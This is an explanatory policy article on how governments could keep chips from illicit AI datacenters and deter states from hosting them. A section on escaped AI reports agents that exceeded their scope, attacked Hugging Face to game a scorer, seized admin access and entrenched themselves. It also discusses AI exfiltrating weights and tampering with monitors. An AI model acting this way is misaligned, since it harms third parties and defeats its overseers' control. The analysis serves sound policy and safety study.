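# International cooperation against illicit AI datacenters and the states that might host them

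## What an illicit AI datacenter is and why the host country matters

An AI datacenter is a building, or a cluster of buildings, where thousands of specialised chips train and run large AI models. The state where it stands, called the host state, has the nearest police, courts and electricity suppliers, so every other government must either get its cooperation or act without it. For most sites this makes no difference, but it matters when the host state tolerates or even welcomes an owner who got the chips in breach of another country's export law, rents them to customers whom another country has barred, or runs something dangerous on them.

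Governments can work together against an illicit AI datacenter by keeping chips away from it, finding it, pressuring its host country and, as a last resort, closing it. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips, but smugglers get around the restrictions. Other measures are only proposals, chiefly a treaty that would limit AI development across borders.

### What is inside, and an example

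Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI hardware, counts buildings as one AI datacenter if they are near each other (its rule of thumb is under 10 kilometres), share a hardware owner or facility operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. That hardware is mostly graphics processors, or GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, though Google uses a custom chip, the TPU. The chips sit in servers with ordinary processors and storage, and switches connect the servers. Epoch AI counts lighting, cooling and losses in the power supply separately because they use electricity without doing any computing.

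The Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, one of the largest AI datacenters, had about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing hardware in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. An illicit site could be far smaller and still be worth worrying about, so a modest example is useful for calculations.

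Take an invented site with 20,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak computing performance of a single H100, which lets one compare sites that use different chips. Suppose for simplicity that the example site really does use H100s. Each has a rated power of 700 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 to allow for the rest of the server, the switches and the storage. That comes to about 1.3 kilowatts (kW) per chip:

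20,000 chips × 1.3 kW = 26,000 kW = 26 MW

Cooling and power losses add to the electricity the site needs. Epoch AI's default multiplier for them is about 1.2 for the large cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, so the site would need a supply of roughly 31 to 36 MW at its peak. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. At that rate, the example site would cost a little over $1.1 billion, most of it for computing hardware. Many states could afford that, but few criminal gangs could.

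How much computing would it do? An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second (a million billion) at the precision that developers commonly use for training. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, because chips sit idle while data moves between them, so assume 40% utilisation. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 7 × 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act provides a legal threshold for comparison with this number. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and they class it as a model with systemic risk. The example site would pass that threshold in about two weeks and reach seven times that amount in 100 days. A site with only 2,900 H100s, whose hardware draws less than 4 MW, could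 reach the threshold in 100 days.

Article 51 uses the 10^25 threshold to categorize models. It does not prohibit training above the threshold, which does not mark the point where training becomes dangerous. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. It also reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. The example site is small by the standards of late 2026, with about a fortieth of New Carlisle's power. By Epoch AI's count, the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the example site's owner would fall further behind the leading developers every year. But the owner might not want to train a leading model, and could use the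 same chips to run one that somebody else trained.

### Why governments aim at hardware

Anyone who has a copy of an AI model can make another for almost nothing and send it anywhere while keeping their own, but a chip can only be in one place at a time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make computing hardware easier for governments to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models. Large sites need so many chips and so much power that outsiders can detect them. Sellers can withhold chips from a buyer. Officials can measure computing power, as in the calculations above. Finally, a handful of companies dominate a few steps of the supply chain.

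Detection is the weakest of these for a site the size of the example. Epoch AI first learns of datacenters from company announcements, news outlets, databases and social media, then estimates their power from satellite images, permits and other documents. The owner of a secret site would not announce it. Epoch AI's list of the largest sites also generally starts at around 100 MW, and it warns that smaller ones are harder to find. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are getting better at distributed training, which lets several datacenters work as one. A cheat could therefore split a big project among sites that each look unremarkable. Another reason is that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

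### Where the chips come from

A finished AI chip is a package containing several pieces of silicon. According to Epoch AI, the logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to it hold data and feed it to the logic die at high speed. Both usually rest on a thin slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large logic dies and eight memory stacks.

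Very few companies can make these parts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading American designers, depend on TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the logic and packages it with memory. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Further up the supply chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Memory makers need these machines too. SK Hynix plans to buy about $8 billion worth by the end of 2027, according to Garg's *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply* (2026).

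Of these steps, advanced packaging and HBM production look like the better ones for a government to monitor if it wants to know where AI chips are going, because almost all of their output ends up in AI hardware. The four American designers took roughly 80 to 85% of TSMC's advanced packaging after TSMC expanded it in 2025, and nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of that year. They used only about 11% of the most advanced logic wafers, since phones, PCs and networking equipment need those as well.

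China is trying to build the whole AI chip supply chain at home. Its main AI chip designer is Huawei, its main foundry is SMIC and its main memory maker is CXMT. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output will equal 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and would still rely partly on foreign parts. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half of the total use a slower kind of memory, and the rest use foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before American export controls took effect in December 2024, or smuggled later.

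CXMT has started making small quantities of an advanced type of HBM, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In late November 2026, Downing still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume (*China's memory giants have a record year*, 2026). Lithography is a harder problem. China has begun producing its own immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV (Li, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, 2026). But James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reported a target of five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, and China's EUV prototype had not yet made a chip.

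All this gives the United States and its partners strong control over who can build at the largest scale, but much less control over small sites. Huawei's output for 2026 is tiny next to Nvidia's, yet it would fill 44 sites like the example. Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, even with Chinese-made HBM alone. China might well not want to spare any, because its own AI companies are short of chips. But chipmakers had already delivered roughly 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide by late 2025, and the example site needs only about one in 750 of them. Export rules can't undo those deliveries, though they can affect who gets later shipments and spare parts.

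### Four things "illicit" can mean

People use the word for quite different situations, and the difference decides who has a right to complain.

The chips may have reached the site in breach of export law. American export rules depend on the buyer as well as the destination. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. BIS (2026) tied the requirement to the company, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that it therefore applies wherever the company is physically located. If a Chinese firm's subsidiary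 opened the example site in a third country and filled it with unlicensed American chips, the site would be illicit in this sense even if no chip ever entered China.

A datacenter can also be illicit even if its owner bought the chips legally, if its customers or their uses break the law. For instance, since 19 November 2026, an American licence requirement has covered chips in datacenters that provide "significant" computing power to companies from those same places, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Satellite images won't show a new customer logging in, and customs checks won't catch the violation because the chips were legal when they arrived.

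A datacenter could also be illicit because it breaches an international agreement, but no treaty now limits AI datacenters, whether by the number of chips in them or by the size of the models trained there. Scher and Thiergart write about pacts that governments "may wish to create" if the risks become more apparent, and they assume a great deal of political will. Proposals often include a ceiling on training computation, which the example site might or might not exceed. If such a treaty came into force, a state that had not joined would ordinarily have no obligations under it and could host the site without breaching it.

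Last, a datacenter may be illicit because its machines run something harmful, such as a criminal hacking service or a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside its developer's control. People dispute how well the word "rogue" fits the incidents so far. Even a fully licensed datacenter in a friendly country could qualify, wherever its chips came from, and its owner might not know. Criminals have long rented servers in places where the police leave them alone, but a state knowingly lending a whole datacenter to a rogue AI is so far only hypothetical.

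A site can fit several of these descriptions at once, or none. An undeclared datacenter, one that its owner has not reported to a body entitled to know of it, may be doing nothing forbidden. The host state may also have no law against any of this, apart from ordinary crime. A shipment that the US government considers smuggling can be a normal import in the country that receives it. Without a treaty, a host government can truthfully call a datacenter lawful while a foreign government truthfully calls it illicit.

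### Whose law applies, and who can enforce it

Suppose the example site is in country A, a cloud company from country B operates it, and most of the customers are in country C. All three governments can claim some authority. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main legal grounds. The territorial principle lets a state govern conduct that takes place on its soil or has substantial effects there. This gives A a claim, and may give C one if the site does damage there. The nationality principle lets a state bind its own citizens and companies when they act abroad, which gives B authority over the operator and C authority over the customers. The United States and China already require their companies by law to answer government requests for data wherever the data is stored.

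A legal claim over a datacenter does not guarantee control of it. According to Richardson and colleagues, control depends on a government's power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. In the example, B can fine the operator or prosecute its directors, and a company with a lot of business in B would probably switch the machines off. C can pursue any customers it can identify. Neither can send officers into the datacenter without A's consent. A can send in its own officers or cut the power. It can also order the operator to keep the machines running, in which case a company that B has told to shut down would have to break one country's law.

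Foreign governments may often have this kind of hold over an operator. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned datacenter projects in 123 countries outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment and 56% of the investment in projects with a reported AI use. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects, with 5% of the investment. Known domestic operators accounted for just 11% of the investment, so a datacenter that a government considers its own may well be operated by a foreign company.

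From this they estimate America's total legal reach, using investment as a stand-in for computing power. They start with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States and add 48% of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76, or 76%

This estimate is rough, as they acknowledge. They could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment, and many Chinese sites are probably missing. The American share may be higher for AI chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025. Using 75% as the share at home and 56% as the American share of AI projects abroad would bring the American total to about 89%.

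Even so, these percentages cover only publicly announced projects, so they offer little reassurance about an illicit site with a willing host. A government that wanted to shelter the example site would choose a local operator, or one from a country that shared its view, rather than Microsoft. B's claim would then disappear or pass to a government that did not intend to use it. The United States would still have considerable influence over the chips before delivery. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project for which they had information on the GPUs. Once the machines are running, only the host government can enter the site without another government's permission.

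However, the lack of an American or Chinese operator is not in itself a warning sign. The same dataset includes more than $10 billion of such projects in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, where Richardson and colleagues think that American influence may consist mainly of steady work on a common AI policy. A government there might close an illicit site as soon as it learned of one, but that depends on the government, and the operator's nationality is a poor guide to what it would do.

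## Judging which states might host one, and why

A government that shelters an illicit AI datacenter either has a reason to do so or can't prevent it. Other governments need to know which, because an offer of money that would win over one host might make no difference to another. The five main possibilities are that the host wants to harm a rival, wants to earn rent, wants AI capability for itself, is too weak to police its territory, or is hosting for a more powerful patron. More than one of these often applies at once, and a new minister can change which matters most.

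### Five kinds of host

Wanting AI capability is the most ordinary motive, and the only one with much evidence behind it so far. The host can train and run models for its companies, universities or armed forces that would be out of reach with the chips it can buy legally. It risks losing foreign suppliers and banks, although a state already under an embargo has less to lose. The best evidence for this motive is who uses the machines. Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026) identifies the buyers as academic institutions. Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need an American licence to enter China, at a huge datacenter in Shanghai. If local researchers and companies use the chips, their demand can explain why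 the host tolerates the datacenter, without assuming that it wants to destabilise America.

A rent-seeking host doesn't much care what the machines do as long as they bring in money, which may come from taxes and electricity sales or from bribes to officials. Hosting puts the country's lawful business at risk, and if it has a large banking or cloud industry, the potential loss could easily outweigh the rent. The host's customers would probably be foreign companies whose owners are hard to trace, and they would pay more than the market price, since anyone who could rent chips openly would do so. Another clue would be an official's relatives among the shareholders.

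Some governments gain nothing from hosting an illicit datacenter. An armed group may control the area, or the customs service may lack the staff to notice what has arrived. The government still risks being blamed, and perhaps a foreign operation on its soil. Signs of real weakness are that it collects no taxes in the area, its police can't go there, and other organised crime flourishes nearby. A government that profits from the site can also claim to be weak, so offering help is a useful test, because a government that wants the site closed has good reason to accept. Even then, local officials may be taking bribes while the ministers in the capital are sincere.

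Hosting a facility for a foreign patron has a Cold War precedent. The Soviet Union, and later Russia, ran a large listening station at Lourdes in Cuba to intercept American communications. Russia was reportedly paying about $200 million a year in rent by the time it announced the closure in 2001, over Cuba's objections. A patron could similarly use a foreign datacenter to get chips that it can't import itself or to hide its involvement. The host gets money, arms or diplomatic protection, but sanctions would probably hit it first, and the patron might abandon it as Russia abandoned Lourdes. To identify such an arrangement, analysts can check who paid for the hardware, who supplies the engineers and who uses the capacity, especially if there is far more of it than the local economy needs.

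Finally, a government may host a site to cause trouble for a rival. It might hope that the site will attack the rival's banks or hospitals in a way that it can disown. It risks retaliation, perhaps armed, and damage from a site that it can't fully control. This motive is the hardest to prove from outside. It would be more plausible if the site ran at a loss, state security officers guarded it and all its victims were in countries that the host disliked. But ordinary criminals also avoid local victims so that they don't annoy the local police. Intercepted orders or a defector's testimony would be much stronger evidence.

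Besides a motive, a host needs money, chips, steady power and engineers who can keep the site running. A friendly state with plenty of chips and lax customs officers could host an illicit datacenter quite easily, while a hostile state with no chips would first need a supplier. A watch list limited to hostile states would therefore leave out some of the likelier hosts.

### What penalty would deter a host

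Suppose the owner of the example site rents out the chips at $2 per chip-hour, and customers use them 70% of the time. There are 8,760 hours in a year:

20,000 × $2 × 8,760 × 0.7 ≈ $245 million

Suppose also that each year there is a 30% chance that other governments detect the site and impose a penalty. A host that cares only about money will lose on average if 30% of the penalty is more than a year's takings:

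penalty > $245 million ÷ 0.3 ≈ $820 million

This treats the state and the owner as one actor, which keeps all the revenue even in a year when it has to pay a penalty. If the state's share were only a fifth, or $49 million, a penalty of more than about $160 million on the state would be enough. But the penalty has to reach the people who take the money, because fining a treasury won't do much to an official whose bribes are in a foreign bank account.

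The 30% also has to be the chance of being punished, not just discovered. If half of all discoveries led only to a diplomatic protest, the chance of punishment would be 15%, and the penalty would have to double to about $1.6 billion.

The owner would also have to pay for electricity and construction. Running at 36 MW all year would cost about $25 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and spreading the $1.1 billion construction cost over five years adds $220 million a year. Together these costs use up the whole $245 million the site would gross at $2 an hour, so it would make little sense to build it from scratch and rent it out at that price. A rent-seeker would need chips it already had, or customers willing to pay a premium because nobody else will serve them. At $3 an hour the site would gross $368 million, and the penalty would have to exceed $1.2 billion.

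The owner could also lose the site. If detection reliably meant losing a new $1.1 billion investment, that loss alone would exceed the $820 million. The threat of losing the site would deter the owner less as the chips aged.

A host with other motives needs a longer formula:

penalty > (rent + political gain − expected danger to the host) ÷ chance of punishment

The political gain is the amount the host would pay each year to cause trouble for its rival. Dividing by 0.3 means every extra $1 million of political gain raises the necessary penalty by $3.3 million. Nobody can measure this gain directly, but governments pay large sums for this purpose. In 2018 the US State Department estimated that Iran gave about $700 million a year to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement that fights Israel. The expected danger is the cost of an accident at home multiplied by its yearly chance, so a 2% chance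 of a $10 billion accident counts as $200 million.

| What the host expects | Net gain per year | Penalty needed at a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rent only | $245 million | $820 million |
| Rent and a political gain of $100 million | $345 million | $1.15 billion |
| Rent and a political gain of $700 million | $945 million | $3.15 billion |
| Rent, a political gain of $100 million and a 2% chance of a $10 billion accident at home | $145 million | $480 million |
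| Rent and a 2.5% chance of a $10 billion accident at home | about zero | none |

Convincing a host that it is in danger could therefore deter it as much as a very large fine, but only if the host expects to suffer the harm itself. If the $10 billion of damage were spread around the world and only 1% of it fell on the host, a 2.5% chance of that damage would reduce the host's expected gain by just $2.5 million. Paying the host more than it expects to make could also work, though other states might then want to be paid too.

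I would not lean on any of these dollar figures, since the price, the chance of punishment and the political gain are all assumptions.

The direction of each effect is more reliable than its size. Deterring a state from hosting takes a larger penalty if it welcomes harm to its rival, and a smaller one if it fears the datacenter it would host.

### Ransomware, state hackers and scam compounds

Governments have tolerated or run other harmful businesses on their soil. Three of these are similar enough to be useful comparisons when judging whether a state would host an illicit datacenter to destabilise a rival.

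Ransomware gangs break into an organisation's computers, encrypt its files and demand money to unlock them. Many have worked from Russia, which doesn't extradite its citizens and has mostly left the gangs alone as long as they spare Russian victims. Some of their programs check for a Russian keyboard setting and stop if they find one. In May 2021 an attack by the gang DarkSide led to the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel for the American East Coast. President Biden pressed President Putin to act, and in January 2022 Russia's security service arrested members of another gang, REvil. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation soon collapsed.

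This is decent evidence that a state will tolerate people who hurt its rivals, and that it may act against them when it wants something in return, but weaker evidence that it would go to any trouble to host them. A ransomware gang needs laptops and some rented servers, often in other countries, so the Russian government could help by doing nothing. The example site needs a large grid connection and a billion dollars' worth of equipment. Somebody in authority would probably have to approve it, which would make it much harder for the government to plead ignorance. The host's own companies also couldn't use any chips that the guests were using.

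North Korea goes further, since its hackers work for the state. American officials blamed it for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about the assassination of Kim Jong Un, and for WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware worm that spread to about 150 countries. The FBI also blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Decades of sanctions have not stopped these attacks, so the threat of more sanctions might not deter North Korea from hosting a datacenter either. WannaCry also infected many computers in Russia and China, North Korea's main supporters, so the regime has at least once released software whose spread it couldn't control.

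Money seems to be the main purpose of most North Korean hacking, and a datacenter is a poor way for the regime to make it. The Bybit theft brought in as much as the example site would gross in six years. The hackers don't need many chips, and a lot of the country's IT workers operate from abroad. The country's electricity supply is also small and unreliable. By South Korean estimates, the country generates roughly 25 terawatt-hours a year, so the example site would use more than 1% of the total. The government could probably supply that much power for a project it cared about, but it would still need a seller for the chips, and it would have good uses of its own for them.

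Scam compounds in South-East Asia are the closest physical match to an illicit AI datacenter, because they are large fixed sites that need power and protection. In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that criminals were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams. Armed groups protect many of the compounds in Myanmar and take a share of the money, so both weak government and local rent-seeking are involved. Hardly anyone thinks the compounds' main purpose is to destabilise the victims' countries. Foreign pressure has had some effect. In late 2023 armed groups attacked the Kokang region on the Chinese border and promised to clear out the scam centres there. China, whose citizens were among the main victims, did little to stop the attack.

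Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet service to several border areas of Myanmar in February 2025, but some scam compounds kept running with generators and Starlink terminals. That would be much harder at the example site. A diesel generator burns about 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so even at 31 MW the site would need around 200,000 litres a day, or about six large tanker trucks. Scammers can also take their phones and move somewhere nearby, whereas moving 20,000 AI chips requires another building with the right cooling and power.

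All this makes me think that toleration for profit is quite plausible,

 and that hosting purely to hurt a rival is much less so. Iran's support for Hezbollah is a better precedent for paying to trouble an enemy, but Iran spent decades training and arming an ally that shares many of its aims. The operators of an illicit datacenter might not be so loyal, and neither might the AI.

### No documented case of deliberate hosting

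As of early December 2026, no government is publicly documented to have deliberately hosted AI chips for someone else's illicit use, whether for rent, for a patron or to harm a rival. The Shanghai datacenter is the closest lead. Raw Story's headline ties it to an alleged spy, and *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (Moon, 2026) describes Bloomberg's evidence of a smuggling network behind such chips. But a link to an alleged spy doesn't establish that the Chinese government planned the site or protects it. Even if the government did either, the obvious motive would be to get better chips for Chinese companies.

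The lack of known cases is only modest evidence that states won't deliberately host illicit AI datacenters. A host would try to keep the arrangement secret, and AI chips have been valuable enough to be worth hiding for only a few years. There is also no treaty yet that a host could help anyone evade. Still, deliberate hosting is so far only a feared possibility, unlike chip smuggling, which governments already face.

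### Could an escaped AI find refuge in a rogue state?

The party seeking a host could also be an AI system that has copied its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of its developer's computers. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives this as a reason why switching off a datacenter might not work. By the time the operators noticed, the AI might already have "begged refuge in the datacenter of some rogue state". The page also suggests that the AI might run smaller copies of itself on stolen computers. It presents these as possibilities and doesn't explain why a state would agree to host the AI.

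For refuge to work, the AI would have to get its weights out, reach suitable hardware and keep running after other governments found it. Hardware may be the easiest of these. Suppose one copy of a large model needs 16 H100s. At 1.3 kW per chip these draw about 21 kW, and at $2 per chip-hour they cost about $280,000 a year to rent. An AI with some stolen money could rent them from a cloud company under a false name, without any government knowing. It would need a state's protection once it was found, because an ordinary cloud company would then close the account. Protection would also matter if the AI wanted to run many copies, since the example site could run 1,250 of them.

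The benefit to the host state is less clear. The AI might offer to hack the host's enemies or do research. But once the weights are on the host's machines, the host can run its own copies under its own rules and doesn't have to let the AI act freely. That would be more like receiving stolen technology, and the host's motive would be to gain the AI's capabilities. Leaving the AI free to act makes more sense for a host that wants to harm a rival, though that host would also have the most to fear from the AI.

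Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer to this because they are concerned with AI that is smarter than people. Such an AI might mislead the host about the danger, or make itself useful until the host couldn't do without it. Whether the host is deterred depends on its own estimate of the danger, which could be badly wrong.

Controlled experiments have shown that AI systems can copy themselves to other machines, but not whether anyone would shelter the copies. A real incident in July 2026 is more informative. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, many of which were impossible to solve in the intended way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an improvised message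 board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents already had a way to work out the answers, but expected an automated scorer to check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI began stopping the tests because of a security alert on 19 July, and later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. It called the incident a "warning shot".

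AI agents can break out of a test environment and use other people's computers without permission, and they can be hard to remove. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, host Dwarkesh Patel cited Hugging Face's finding that the agents that attacked it had set up self-restarting processes on 11 machines, so the company had to wipe and rebuild a core cluster. But there is no sign that any government sheltered the agents, or that they looked for one that would. Cotra, one of the investigators, said the agents barely thought about humans at all. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses the attack as a running example and says that breaking in and breaking out have both happened, while full escape is still hypothetical.

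The public record is incomplete, however. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate what happened inside OpenAI after 13 July. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had said very little about what the agents did with their administrator access, and quoted Patel's view that the public evidence is consistent with the agents having gone further. This lack of information is a reason to want more disclosure, but it isn't evidence of an escape.

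Cotra thinks future agents may plausibly try to set up outside their AI company, either by taking their own weights or by running an open model with instructions to help them. She worries more about agents that stay inside, where they could use the company's chips, recruit each new model and tamper with the systems meant to catch them. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), written in late August, she expected that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. If she is right, the most dangerous site might be a licensed one in a friendly country, where the host state could send in the police.

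Several experts object to calling any of this "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the AI "was asked to do something, and it did it", by cheating. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge similarly told Fortune (2026) that the models kept to the goal OpenAI had set and found an unexpected way to reach it. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, Oli Buckley of Loughborough University warned that the word implies motives that the evidence doesn't support. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) also criticizes the word, but takes the incidents seriously.

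Haggstrom replied in *Going rogue* that an AI can be just as dangerous when it relentlessly pursues the goal people gave it. The critics are right that the agents didn't invent a new ultimate goal, but the agents didn't just do as they were told either. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified vulnerability, and that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and joined in anyway. Whatever one calls this, they were outside their developer's control for those few days.

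A host state might tell an AI system to attack only a rival's networks, but the system might attack others anyway. OpenAI's agents also had clear limits, yet they attacked Hugging Face, which was not on their list of targets.

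## Choosing whether to act alone, with allies or with rivals

Most governments can do little on their own to keep AI chips away from states that might host illicit datacenters, because they make no AI chips and so have none to withhold. The United States already does a great deal alone, but any country that handles the chips carelessly can undermine its rules, which is the main reason to look for partners.

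### Why one country's rules leak

Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands each hold a vital part of the chip supply chain, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues add Japan, which makes some of the most sophisticated chipmaking equipment. Each of these governments can block or allow the sale of something that buyers would struggle to replace. The United States restricted exports of chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, but Japan's matching rules took effect only in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. The late start wasn't the only reason these machines reached China, since ASML said it was mostly catching up on older orders.

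Smugglers also choose their route. Suppose the owner of the example site orders 20,000 chips through middlemen, and the shipments could pass through any of ten countries. Customs officers in nine of the countries stop half of all illicit shipments, while those in the tenth stop none. If the smuggler sent 2,000 chips through each country, customs would stop 9,000 of them, or 45% of the order. But the smuggler can avoid these losses by sending all the chips through the tenth country.

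Improving the nine hubs would make no difference, even if they stopped every shipment. But if officers in the tenth stopped just one shipment in five, the smuggler would lose at least 4,000 chips, worth $120 million at an assumed $30,000 each.

Real smugglers have less freedom than this, because an order for 20,000 AI chips looks strange if it comes from a small country with hardly any datacenters, and a seller who noticed could refuse it. Suppose the tenth hub can take 6,000 chips before anyone gets suspicious. The other 14,000 have to go through guarded hubs, where officers stop 7,000 of them, or 35% of the whole order. So the countries that make the chips can partly make up for an uncooperative hub by watching how many chips go there. A hub can also tighten its own rules, as Malaysia did in July 2025 when it began requiring a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export or tranship American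 AI chips.

The closest real case is the export restrictions that the United States and more than 30 other countries imposed on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics found that Russia's imports of goods useful on the battlefield were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the invasion. Many came through China, Hong Kong and Turkey, though Russia paid more for them. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that Chinese exporters' prices for controlled goods rose 87% between 2021 and 2024 when sold to Russia, compared with 9% for the same goods sold elsewhere. AI chips should be easier to control than the cheap components in a missile because so few companies make them, but even a large coalition can't guarantee that controls will work if it has a few gaps.

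Cloud customers can switch countries more easily than smugglers can reroute shipments. If cloud companies in one country must check who their customers are, a barred customer can rent from a company in another country the same day, without paying to ship anything. The ten-hub calculation therefore fits remote access better than it fits smuggling.

Governments also need each other's records. Taiwan's customs service might record 1,000 servers leaving for Malaysia, and Malaysia's might record 400 of them leaving for a third country, which never records their arrival. None of the three could trace the whole diversion from its own records. Sharing also saves money, because ten governments watching the same suspected sites separately would each have to buy the same satellite images. The export enforcement agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand set up a group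 for this kind of sharing in 2023. But the more members a group has, the more likely it is that one of them will warn a site's owner.

Joint action is also slow. The main forum for coordinating controls on goods with military uses, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members and decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block changes. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is not a member. Coordinating chip controls therefore requires a different group, and there are three main ideas about who should be in it.

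### The United States on its own

American export law extends to some goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item can need an American licence if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly all advanced chip factories use American equipment, so the rule can cover a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan for a buyer in a third country. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security enforced the rule with a $300 million penalty on Seagate, which had kept selling disk drives to Huawei after its main competitor stopped.

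Acting alone is the quickest option, since nobody else has to agree. It works well against companies that need American technology, customers or banks, but not against a local operator who already has the chips.

People who want to slow down AI development, and not just police it, also disagree about whether the United States needs partners. *America First* argues that the United States might be able to set the pace alone, because only one country can produce a frontier model. The usual case for global coordination assumes that China would otherwise overtake the United States. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) favours starting with American rules and widening them later. It points out that an American slowdown would also slow China, whose companies would have weaker American models to steal or to distil (train their own models on the outputs). *How could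 the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues instead that a one-sided slowdown doesn't work because the other side has no reason to stop.

A lead in making new models is not much help against a datacenter owner who only wants to run an existing one, even if *America First* is right about the frontier. A slowdown at home makes the owner's task easier, because existing models stay competitive for longer.

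A government that acts alone can also change its policy without consulting others. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that sorted countries into tiers and capped chip exports to most of them. The Trump administration dropped it that May. In July it allowed sales to China of the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip that it had blocked in April. Phenomenal World (2025) quotes a letter of protest from security experts and former officials of Trump's first administration, who called the move "a strategic misstep". An ally that had turned away Chinese customers to match the American position would have had good reason to regret losing those sales.

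### A coalition of democracies

Two proposals for a democratic coalition came out in June 2026. One, from Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, is mainly about where to build datacenters. They propose a "compute coalition", a loose network of partners with no formal organisation and no need to agree on everything. They think the United States can't build enough by itself, because its power grid is short of spare capacity, local opposition is growing and some foreign customers must by law keep their data in their own countries. They also warn against relying on the Gulf. Its governments have close ties to China, and in March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain.

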